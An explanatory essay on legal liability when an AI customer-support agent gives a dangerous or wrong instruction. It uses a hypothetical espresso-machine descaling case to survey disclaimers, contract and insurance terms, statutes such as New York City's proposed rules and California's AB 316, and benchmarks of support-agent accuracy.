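On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service, covering both AI agents and ordinary phone menus. The city government considers them the first of their kind in the country (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The public comment period ends in December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026), so the rules are not yet law.

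New York City's proposed rules would require companies to connect customers to a person quickly if the chatbot could not help (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*). Companies would also have to disclose the automation at the start, and failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). If a company offered no route to a person, the city would presume a violation, though the company could rebut this (Brinsa, 2026, *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*). When no employee is free, the company could offer an alternative such as a callback.

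According to Brinsa, a company would commit a deceptive and unconscionable practice if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to unhelpful menus or gave them "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". Sundaram describes the ban similarly. Neither account makes clear whether wrong answers, like unhelpful menus, must be repeated to break the rule. If so, one bad descaling answer would not break it, but an agent that kept omitting the pressure step might.

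The city seems to have had in mind customers stuck in a loop, who know the agent has failed and want a human. The espresso customer received a fluent answer and had no reason to ask for a human. The proposed record-keeping could also miss this customer. Companies would have to count, at least once a year, how many conversations the system resolved without a human and how many involved a customer who had already used it in the previous 72 hours. If a customer read the descaling steps, closed the chat and went to hospital, the conversation could easily count as resolved.

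Violators would owe restitution to the people they harmed, plus fines from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for repeated ones. Restitution usually means returning money the customer paid, so it may not compensate a customer for burns.

A more general clause could matter more to this customer. Brinsa reports that under it, using or relying on a technology would no longer be a defence to a violation of any law the department enforces. The clause is broader than Utah's rule on generative AI. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the FTC. The city has already sued CarGurus, a car-shopping site, over alleged junk fees, false advertising and a misleading AI chatbot.

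## Do disclaimers, customer carelessness or the AI's autonomy excuse the company?

Even if the espresso machine's owner has a good claim, the company might defend itself by pointing to a notice under the chat box, its terms of use, the manual the customer didn't read, or the AI's unpredictability. In the United States it might also invoke section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content. No known ruling addresses any of these defences in a case about a support agent's operating instructions, so what follows about the espresso machine is inference.

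### "AI can make mistakes"

Many companies put a notice like this next to their chatbots. The notice could make the customer's reliance on the answer unreasonable, count as a warning of danger, or help exclude liability by contract. A notice that does one of these things may not do the others.

On reliance, companies can cite *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and found the answer suspicious. He knew within 90 minutes that it was false, according to law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

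Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated notices that ChatGPT could be wrong. According to the American think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also warned him more specifically that it could not open his link to the complaint and had no information about the period when it was filed.

The espresso customer had no such clues, because the descaling steps looked normal and the agent gave no sign that it was missing part of the manual. Walters was also a weak claimant. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that Walters lost on two other independent grounds, because he could prove neither fault nor recoverable damages. She doubts that notices will remain as effective when people trust AI more.

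In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to apply *Walters* at an early stage of a similar case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck, an activist, is suing Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including claims that he had a criminal record. Google argued that its accuracy notices made it unreasonable to believe the statements. The judge let the case continue because the court had no evidence of how prominent the notices were, what they contained or who had seen them. A deployer would likewise have to prove that its notice was on the customer's screen the day the customer received the instructions.

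The Munich ruling against Google did not decide what a clear AI notice would have achieved, though it is sometimes described as rejecting such notices. The philosopher Boyd (2026) writes in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* that Google relied on the line "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". But LG München I found (para. 43) that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users normally had no reason to check it. The discrepancy may be due to timing, since Boyd quotes the line as it read in July 2026, while the overviews in the case dated from January. The court rejected the argument that users could check the links. It also said that constant checking would make the overviews much less useful, a point that applies with or without a notice.

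That point seems even stronger for a support agent. The same notice appears beside right and wrong answers, so it cannot help the customer tell them apart. If the agent omits the pressure step in one of every 100 answers, an owner who obeyed the notice would open the manual 100 times, on average, to catch one omission, and might as well skip the agent. Boyd compares such notices to a friend saying he is "only human" after confidently giving wrong directions, for which he still owes an apology.

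A company would have a better argument if it put a link to the relevant manual page directly below the answer. The customer could then check the answer in a few seconds, and would look more careless for ignoring the link.

### Can a general notice warn about a boiler?

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is not a warning that the boiler is dangerous, though the company might also argue that anyone who knows an answer may be wrong knows that following it may be unsafe. A customer who took the notice seriously might expect a wrong answer to leave some limescale in the machine, but wouldn't necessarily expect to be scalded.

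In *Lambert*, the Canadian floor sealer case, the court found even a caution about flames too general because it did not mention pilot lights. A notice that mentions neither heat nor pressure and doesn't explain how to avoid injury would be much less adequate.

After the extension cord incident, Bunnings put a more specific notice above its chat box, referring people with electrical or plumbing questions to a tradesperson. A customer who read that notice and then rewired a plug would have a weaker claim. But if the agent still confidently gave six steps, the customer could argue that the steps diluted the notice, much as the word "Safety" diluted the warning on the cleaning fluid in *Maize*.

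An espresso machine company could display the same warning above every answer about the machine, telling owners to release the pressure and let the machine cool before opening the cap. That warning would probably be adequate, but only because it includes the step the agent left out.

### Terms that exclude liability

Some companies go further and try to exclude liability in their terms of use. Bunnings, for example, states that reliance on its agent is "at your sole risk". The best argument for such a term is that the chat is free and optional, and that a company might stop offering it if it could not limit the risk.

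The company first has to show that the customer agreed to the disclaimer. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an American appeals court held that people who downloaded free software were not bound by terms they could have seen only by scrolling past the download button. A link at the bottom of a chat window could raise the same problem. A guest who is burned while standing beside the machine has not agreed to the disclaimer either.

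British law protects the customer's claim for the burns from disclaimers. Under section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader cannot use a contract term or a notice to exclude or limit liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and consumers do not accept a risk merely because they knew about the notice. A term or notice can exclude liability for the other 2,000 of the loss only if it is fair. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), decided under an earlier statute, the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. The words "without responsibility", which protected the bank from liability in *Hedley Byrne*, would therefore be much less useful against a consumer today.

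The result is similar under EU law. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, courts may find a term unfair if it excludes liability for a consumer's death or injury, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. Germany is stricter and invalidates standard terms that exclude liability for negligently caused injury. If the customer has a claim under the Product Liability Directive, Article 15 prevents the company from excluding or limiting any of it by contract, including the 500 for the worktop.

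American states differ widely on whether they enforce waivers of negligence claims. Many enforce clear ones, such as those that gyms and ski resorts ask customers to sign, but Virginia does not enforce them for personal injury. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's waiver, partly because patients needed the service and could not bargain over the terms. For warranty claims, courts presume under section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code that limiting damages for injuries caused by consumer goods is unconscionable.

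A deployer's disclaimer would probably hold up best in a state that readily enforces gym waivers. Even there, the customer could argue that gym members expect some risk of injury, while people who ask how to clean a coffee machine are trying to avoid it.

The New York State Senate bill *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) would stop companies from disclaiming liability when a chatbot they use in place of a human representative gives incorrect information that causes loss. Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot would not be enough to avoid liability. A company could avoid it by correcting the information and substantially curing the harm within 30 days of learning about it. A company could fix a wrong fare this way but could hardly cure a burn, and the bill's separate rule on bodily harm has no such exception. That rule also covers third parties, such as the guest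 beside the machine.

The bill is not law. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) shows it in committee since January 2026. New York's legislature adjourned in early June after passing other AI measures, including one on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026).

### What if the customer was careless too?

The company can argue that the customer was partly to blame, but it normally has to prove this. If it succeeds, most legal systems reduce the damages by the customer's share of the responsibility, a rule that American lawyers call comparative fault. California's general negligence statute, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes people responsible for injuries they carelessly cause "except so far as" the injured person carelessly brought the injury on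 themselves.

The printed manual is the obvious place for the company to start. The customer owned correct instructions and did not read them. The reply is that the company offered the agent so that customers would not have to search the manual. An English judge accepted similar reasoning in *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), where the buyer of a lease had relied on a solicitor's careless answer. He refused to reduce the damages for the buyer's failure to make other enquiries, because the buyer had done exactly what the seller intended. (If a court finds that relying on the answer was unreasonable, a claim for negligent misrepresentation fails completely, so the company would rather make the point there.)

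The company has a better argument when the danger was obvious. If steam hissed out when the customer first turned the cap, and the customer kept turning, a court could easily assign them part of the blame. It would be harder to blame someone who had no warning before the water burst out. Confidently worded instructions may also make a danger less obvious, because a customer who feels that the machine is warm may assume the steps are safe on a warm machine.

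A customer whose machine has a pressurized boiler might type the model number of one without. If the agent then gives the correct steps for the model entered, the company can argue that it made no mistake. But if the two model numbers differ by one letter, a careful company would expect customers to confuse them and would have the agent ask for the number on the label. A court could reasonably divide the blame between the company and the customer.

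If the court puts the customer's share of the fault at 25%, the customer recovers 4,500 (6,000 × 0.75). The court sets this percentage by judgement, and some American states bar the claim entirely once the customer's share reaches a certain level.

| Rule | Customer 25% at fault | Customer 50% at fault | Customer 60% at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always reduce in proportion (UK, California) | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
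| No recovery above 50% (Texas) | 4,500 | 3,000 | 0 |
| No recovery at 50% or more (Georgia) | 4,500 | 0 | 0 |
| No recovery for any contributing fault (Maryland, Virginia) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table's figures apply only if the whole 6,000 is otherwise recoverable in negligence. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court can also reduce or refuse compensation because of the customer's fault (Article 13). If the directive covered only 4,500 of the loss, a 25% reduction would leave 3,375.

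### Can the company blame the AI?

A California statute now bars deployers from arguing that they aren't negligent because the model wrote the words that caused the accident. The argument is that nobody chose those words, no employee could have predicted them, and negligence law concerns human choices. The Hamm court also rejected a version of this argument.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Such a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording is broad enough to cover both a retailer that runs an agent and the supplier that built it.

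Under the statute, defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that another person or company was at fault. Opponents had asked for roughly these protections. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that an earlier draft would exclude any evidence about how an AI worked, even when it was relevant to those questions. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence, according to a California Legislature bill analysis (2025).

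It is unclear how much AB 316 changes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant that had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and noted that claimants still have to prove every element of their case. Under AB 316, the espresso company could not argue that the model acted autonomously when it omitted the pressure step, but it could still argue that it had asked the descaling question 300 times, had never seen the omission and could not reasonably have foreseen it. These arguments can sound very similar, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

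*Walters* shows how much the permitted argument can help a company. Walters claimed that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that the program would make things up. Cason rejected this because it would make an AI developer liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts to prevent errors as industry-leading. An injured customer in California could lose in the same way, even with AB 316 in force.

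Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry standards because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own. An espresso manufacturer has no such influence, and it might even struggle to show that it met a standard set by AI companies with far more money.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why a retailer is generally not liable for dangerous advice in a customer's product review. A content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

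A deployer would have its strongest claim to immunity if its agent only found and displayed other people's text. For example, if a retailer's agent copied an incorrect descaling procedure word for word from a manufacturer's manual, the retailer could plausibly argue that the information came from someone else.

Most newer support agents write their own answers. Schneier and Sanders make this point about Google's AI summaries, which rewrite other people's words instead of relaying them. In the espresso case, the manual was correct, but the agent left out the pressure step. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court explained that a website could lose its immunity by removing the word "not" from a user's message saying that someone did not steal a painting, because the edit would create the falsehood. Removing the pressure step from a correct procedure likewise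 creates the danger.

Courts have only begun to apply section 230 to generative AI. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses *Bouck*, in which a court let claims against a social media platform proceed on the theory that its generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The ruling is preliminary and does not bind other courts. Google did not rely on section 230 in any of its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case. A retailer running its own agent on its own website would have even less reason to expect protection.

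### Who can prove what the agent wrote?

Most of these arguments depend on the exact words in the chat. The deployer usually holds the log, or its AI supplier does if the supplier hosts the agent. The customer may have only a memory of the answer.

A screenshot makes it much easier to prove what the AI said. Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada one, according to Lenczner Slaght, and the airline never disputed the wording. In Munich, Google questioned whether its overviews had appeared, but LG München I accepted emails with copies of the overviews attached and a printout of a later results page (paragraph 32). However, the publishers were asking for an interim injunction, which requires less proof than a full trial.

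A customer without a screenshot may not be able to reproduce the error by asking the agent the same question again. A rare error is as hard for a customer to reproduce as it is for a company to find through testing, and the company may have fixed the agent since the accident. Even if the agent repeats the omission, that shows only that it can make the mistake, not that it did so on the day of the accident.

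Asking the agent what it wrote earlier is even less reliable. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI produced a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams allowed him to use this alleged admission for now, because Delaware's test at that stage is only whether a claim is possible. At trial, a company could reply that the admission was also false.

It is better to ask the company for the log quickly, since some companies delete logs after a few weeks. In the EU and the UK, customers have a right to a copy of their personal data, which normally includes a chat linked to their account. The company generally has a month to respond. Once a lawsuit begins, a court can order the company to disclose the log if it still exists.

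If the log is gone, American federal courts can penalise the company for failing to take reasonable steps to keep it after it should have expected a lawsuit. But they can presume that the log was unfavourable only if the company deleted it to keep it from the customer. Routine deletion before anyone complained would probably carry no penalty. The customer would then have to rely on their own testimony, perhaps supported by a message to a friend or by someone who was in the kitchen. A court could believe the customer, especially if the burns fit the account and the AI makes the same omission in the company's own tests.

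Deleting logs can also hurt the company, because it may then be unable to show that the customer typed the wrong model number or that a warning about the boiler appeared above the answer.

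## How is the loss shared between retailer, manufacturer and AI supplier?

The espresso customer needs to sue only one company that is liable and can pay. That company can then try to recover some or all of the money from the others or from an insurer. No court seems to have divided the loss from a support agent's wrong operating instruction, so the conclusions here about the espresso machine are inferences from general rules, published contracts and insurance policy wordings.

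### Joint liability and contribution

Under joint and several liability, each company responsible for the same harm owes the injured person the full amount. A company that pays more than its share can bring a contribution claim to make another responsible company pay its part. Suppose a court finds the retailer in version B 70% responsible for the accident, because it never tested the descaling question, and the AI supplier 30% responsible, because its search software separated the warning from the procedure. The customer can collect all 6,000 from the retailer, which can then claim 1,800 from the supplier.

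The rule matters most when one of the companies is bankrupt. If the supplier cannot pay, joint liability makes the retailer cover the supplier's 1,800 share. Under several liability, where each company owes only its own share, the customer would recover 4,200 and lose the other 1,800. English law and the EU's Product Liability Directive use joint liability, while American states vary. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the full amount only if its own share exceeds 50%. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the compensation for pain.

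A company can claim contribution only from someone who is also liable to the customer. In version A, the manufacturer wrote the manual and ran the agent, and the shop that sold the machine had nothing to do with the answer, so only the AI supplier is left to share the cost. In version B, the manufacturer's manual contained the step missing from the agent's answer, so the retailer cannot expect a contribution from the manufacturer and, as in version A, must seek one from the AI supplier.

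The deployer may not bother to seek contribution for a loss of 6,000. A claim for 1,800 would barely cover a lawyer's first letters, and in many American states a company that settles with the customer can seek contribution only if the settlement also releases the other company from the customer's claim. Contribution matters much more when the burns are severe or the same error injures many people.

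### When does a retailer lose its protection as a seller?

American law traditionally made every seller in the chain strictly liable for a defective product, including a shop that only resold a sealed box. Many states now have innocent-seller statutes, which send most of these claims to the manufacturer instead. Under section 82.003 of the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a seller that did not make the product is liable for harm it causes only if the claimant proves one of seven exceptions. One applies when the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, and two others concern what the seller told people.

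The first of these covers a seller that had substantial control over an inadequate instruction that "accompanied the product". A retailer controls its own agent, but an answer the agent gave eight months after the sale did not accompany the product, unless the agent had replaced the printed manual.

The other exception fits a chat better, because it covers a wrong factual statement that the customer relied on "in obtaining or using the product". But the statement must be express, and the customer must show that at least some of the harm would have been avoided if it had been true. As with express warranties, an assurance that the cap is safe to open would qualify more easily than a list of steps that doesn't mention the pressure.

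The customer may be able to avoid the statute. It applies to claims over harm "allegedly caused by a defective product", whether the claimant calls them negligence, misrepresentation or anything else. In version B the machine works properly and the complaint is about the answer, so a negligence claim against the retailer arguably falls outside the statute. The retailer would reply that the steam came from the product, but this seems weak because the law is meant to protect shops from other companies' mistakes. Washington State's statute is clearer because it leaves sellers liable for their own negligence and for breaking an express warranty.

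Texas's section 82.002 requires the manufacturer to cover a seller's losses from a product liability suit, including reasonable legal fees, whatever the outcome. The manufacturer does not have to cover losses caused by the seller's own negligence, or by another act for which the seller is independently liable. A retailer that sold a machine with a faulty boiler could therefore recover its losses from the manufacturer, but a retailer whose AI agent left out the pressure step probably could not.

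In a case about Amazon, the Texas Supreme Court held that a company is not a "seller" under this law if it never held title to the goods, even if it controls the transaction and delivery. An online marketplace would therefore not be strictly liable for an espresso machine that someone else sells on its site. But it would probably have no claim to the manufacturer's indemnity under section 82.002, and it could still be negligent if its own AI agent told the buyer how to open the boiler.

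### Does the manufacturer answer for the retailer's agent?

If the retailer's agent misread a correct manual, the manufacturer is usually not responsible, because it did not choose the software, write the answer or have any chance to stop it. The manufacturer could plausibly be responsible if it supplied the agent, approved its answers, or knew about the error and did nothing. It could also be responsible if the manual was correct but badly arranged, with the pressure warning 20 pages away from the descaling procedure. Human readers could miss a warning placed like that, so a court might find the manual itself inadequate, and the retailer could use the same fact to seek contribution from the manufacturer.

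The result changes when the agent repeats an error from the manual. Suppose the manufacturer left out the pressure step, and the retailer's agent copied the procedure word for word. The instructions were then already defective on the day of the sale, which removes the timing problem that makes other product claims over chat answers so difficult. The manufacturer might argue that the customer never opened the manual, but the faulty procedure still reached the customer through the agent. A manufacturer that sends manuals to retailers can easily foresee that they will load them into a support agent.

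The retailer would have a good defence to negligence here, because retailers can normally rely on a manufacturer's instructions. In Texas it could still lose its protection as a seller if the copied text contained a false statement of fact, because that exception applies even to a careful seller. It would then ask the manufacturer to indemnify it. The manufacturer could object that the retailer was independently liable for its own statement, but a retailer that only repeated the manual seems to be the kind of seller the indemnity is meant to protect.

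The loss is easiest to split when the manufacturer corrects the manual and the retailer's agent keeps using the old one. Both companies have then contributed to the accident, and their shares depend largely on whether the retailer received the correction and how long it had to act on it.

| What went wrong | Customer's most likely target | Who probably bears most of the loss, before supplier contracts and insurance |
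| --- | --- | --- |
| Version A: manual correct, agent omits the step | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Version B: manual correct, agent omits the step | Retailer | Retailer |
| Version B: manual omits the step, agent repeats it | Manufacturer, possibly the retailer too | Manufacturer |
| Version B: manual corrected, agent uses the old version | Either | Both, with more for the retailer if it ignored the correction |

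### What do AI suppliers promise?

Courts divide responsibility between companies only where the companies have not already done so by contract. Deployers and AI suppliers nearly always have a contract, and the standard terms put most of the risk of a wrong answer on the deployer.

Sierra and Intercom both sell support agents. In Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement* (2026), last updated in August, the deployer acknowledges that answers may be "inaccurate, incomplete or otherwise inappropriate" and accepts responsibility for checking their accuracy before relying on them. Intercom's *Additional Product Terms*, which cover its agent Fin, tell deployers not to rely on answers, or encourage others to, without an independent check such as human review.

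These clauses are hard to reconcile with how the product is used. A company buys a support agent to give customers immediate answers without an employee, so nobody can review the descaling steps before the customer reads them. In practice, the company can only test the agent beforehand and sample its answers afterwards.

The model developers' terms are similar. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the deployer to decide whether answers suit its purpose and whether a human should review them, and to tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 made deployers "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the limit on liability and the indemnity for intellectual property.

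An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal bills. All four companies offer one, but only for claims that their services, or in some cases the answers, infringe intellectual property, such as a copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, extend this indemnity to answers, with several exclusions. None of these indemnities covers a claim by a customer who was burned.

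The deployer's promises can be broader. The May 2025 agreement required the deployer to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the deployer's applications or content, and a support agent is such an application. Intercom's terms have much the same effect. Its product terms class Fin's answers as the deployer's "Customer Data", and its *Terms of Service* (2025) make the deployer responsible for the accuracy of that data and require the deployer to indemnify Intercom against claims about it. Together, the two documents appear to make the retailer pay if the espresso customer sues Intercom over Fin's answer.

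| Supplier | Cap on most claims | Supplier indemnifies the deployer for | Deployer indemnifies the supplier for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims about the platform, not its answers | Claims that its materials or the agent it built broke the law, or infringed intellectual property or privacy rights |
| Intercom | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims about the service, not its answers | Claims about "Customer Data", which includes answers |
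| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims, including about answers | Claims about inputs, or about use that breaks certain terms |
| OpenAI (May 2025) | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims, including about answers | Claims about its applications and content |

The caps in these terms generally do not limit what the deployer owes under its indemnity. Most of the suppliers also leave their own intellectual property indemnities uncapped, though Intercom's appears to fall under the cap.

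A cap of 12 months' fees would rarely affect a claim for one espresso accident, but it could matter a great deal if the agent repeated the error. Suppose 10,000 owners ask about descaling, 100 get the dangerous answer and 50 are injured, each losing 6,000, for a total of 300,000. If the retailer pays its supplier 120,000 a year, the retailer must bear at least 180,000 even if the supplier caused the whole problem. Under Sierra's agreement, several claims do not raise the limit.

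The retailer would also struggle to collect the first 120,000. Since the supplier does not promise accuracy, the retailer must show that it broke some other promise. Sierra, for example, warrants that its platform will work substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation described a search that keeps warnings with their procedures, and the search failed to do so, the retailer would have a claim. But Sierra prohibits deployers from reverse-engineering the platform, which makes the cause of the failure harder to establish. The contract also excludes indirect and consequential losses, and the parties might dispute whether that exclusion covers compensation paid to a burned customer.

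There is a reasonable case for these terms when the supplier is a model developer, because it serves many companies and cannot know which of them sell machines with pressurized boilers, while the manufacturer knows where the danger is. The case is weaker when the supplier is a vendor that builds the finished agent and designs the search, because the deployer can neither see nor repair faults in that part of the system.

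These are published standard terms, and a large retailer may negotiate better ones. Courts may refuse to apply some clauses. British law requires many exclusions in standard business contracts to be reasonable, and German courts can strike out unfair standard terms between companies. Many American courts will not use an indemnity to make one company pay for the other's negligence unless the contract clearly provides for it.

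### When can the customer sue the AI supplier directly?

The customer did not sign the supplier's contract with the deployer, so the caps and disclaimers in that contract do not limit what the customer can claim. A direct claim against the supplier is most attractive if the deployer is bankrupt or the evidence shows the supplier's software caused the error.

The customer still needs a legal basis for a claim, and in negligence a model developer could deny that it owed a duty to someone using another company's service. In product liability, Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) makes a component supplier liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. If a court treats software as a product, a vendor that built the espresso agent and loaded its manuals could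 easily meet the second condition. A developer that only sold access to a general-purpose model probably would not. The customer would then have to show that the model itself was defective, and occasional omissions may not be enough.

The retailer may bear the loss even if a claim against the AI supplier succeeds. If the retailer agreed to an indemnity that covers the claim, the supplier can recover what it pays from the retailer. The supplier would bear only the losses the indemnity does not cover, possibly including those caused by its own negligence.

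Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act, the pending federal bill that would shift liability towards AI developers.

### Does the deployer's insurance cover the answer?

A company's general liability policy usually pays when the company is liable for injuring someone or damaging their property. Many policies do not mention AI. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), says these policies may therefore cover AI risks by default, which insurers call silent coverage. Under such a policy, the retailer's insurer would probably pay for the burns and the worktop. Standard policies usually exclude damage to goods the company itself made or sold, so the 900 for the machine might still be uninsured.

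Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to remove this cover with standard wording. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes policy forms that insurers can adopt, and it issued three exclusions for generative AI:

- Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
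- Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- Form CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

The CG 40 48 endorsement would not affect the espresso claim, but CG 40 47 could leave the deployer uninsured for the burns. CG 35 08 could do the same to a manufacturer with separate products cover, because standard policies treat a company's instructions and warnings as part of its product.

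The exclusions are short and broad. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), CG 35 08, applies to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. If the agent only repeated a mistake in the manual, the insurer could argue that the customer would never have seen the mistake without the agent, and the company could answer that the injury arose from the manual. No leading case has tested the wording, so nobody yet knows which argument would succeed.

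The definition of generative AI also limits the exclusion. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, quotes the definition as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". An older chatbot that picks from scripted answers, as Air Canada's probably did, would not meet it. A policy with the exclusion could therefore cover a wrong descaling step that an employee typed into a script, but not the same step written by a language model.

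Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, and she expected rapid adoption of some kind of AI exclusion. Some insurers may hesitate because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell to companies that use AI throughout their business. Others may prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium.

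A deployer might turn to errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over faulty professional work. The technology version could pay for liability from software errors, according to the law firm Fenwick. It suits a case like Air Canada's, where the customer lost only money. But these policies commonly exclude bodily injury, leaving it to the general liability policy. If that policy now excludes generative AI, neither would pay for the burns. The insurer Berkley has gone further by introducing an exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' liability and fiduciary policies. It applies to almost any use of AI, including creating or distributing content.

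Insurers are also starting to sell cover for AI mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines a safety standard, independent tests and insurance. According to Fortune (2025), it planned policies for both AI vendors and their customers, priced by how safe the system is. The article's examples were an agent that leaks personal data, invents a company policy or misquotes tax information, which are mainly financial or privacy risks.

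ElevenLabs, which supplies AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with a policy based on this standard. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and it says companies can now insure against an agent giving a customer incorrect information. The announcement omits the insurer's name and the policy's limits and exclusions, so it is unclear whether the policy would cover a scald as well as a misquoted price. Before relying on such cover for operating instructions, a deployer would need to ask whether it includes bodily injury and whether it protects the deployer or only the supplier.

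Even a good insurance policy may not pay the espresso machine claim. Large companies often agree to pay the first part of every claim themselves, and a claim of 6,000 could easily fall below that amount. The exclusions matter more if a customer is permanently disabled, or if the same omission injures dozens of people before anyone notices.

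## Do these rules make companies invest in accuracy?

A company has a financial reason to make its support agent more accurate if the improvement costs less than the claims and lost business it prevents. Researchers have measured how often support agents err and, less thoroughly, what reduces the errors. Nobody seems to have counted how many customers make a claim after a wrong answer, so any comparison of the costs has to use invented figures.

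### How often do support agents get it wrong?

Some of the best evidence from live conversations comes from *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a support agent that the technology company T-Tech uses for its referral programme, where customers earn rewards for inviting friends. Professional assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's conversations that they reviewed, compared with 25.9% for the older scripted bot. In a separate review of 722 stretches of conversation, they found a critical error in 0.7%, well under the company's limit of 5%. If a manufacturer's agent had the same rate over a million conversations a year, about 7,000 of them would contain a critical error. It is unclear whether an error rate measured on questions about a referral programme would also apply to instructions for operating a boiler.

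Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, give much more varied results. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank with 698 documents and 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card. The agent had to find the relevant rules, talk to a simulated customer and leave the bank's records in exactly the right state. The best model in March 2026 succeeded in 25.5% of attempts. By 1 December the best score was 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. On a related test of telecoms troubleshooting, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3%.

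Much of this gap probably comes from having to search for documents. The telecoms test largely gives the agent its procedures at the start, while the banking agent has to find them, and an average banking task needs about 19 documents. A descaling question usually needs a page or two of one manual, so it should be much easier. Benchmark scores also depend on the quality of the answer keys. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of an earlier airline test's 50 tasks.

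Omissions seem to be common even when the agent otherwise does its job. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and utilities. It checked separately whether the agent reached the right result and whether it followed the required process, for example by telling a customer that the bank also needed the complaint in writing. The agents reached the right result in 69% of runs, but both reached it and followed the process in only 14%. The process check was strict, since one missed requirement failed the whole run. Still, an agent that explains descaling correctly but leaves out the pressure step makes a similar mistake.

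Repair questions are closer to operating instructions. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data, without giving them any manuals. Another model rated each answer as safe or unsafe. On phone repair, three of the six models scored below 0.25 out of 1 for safety. The weakest model on safety often gave too little warning about hazards such as batteries. GPT-5.4 did best, with 0.88 on computer repair in English. More complete or practical answers were not necessarily safer.

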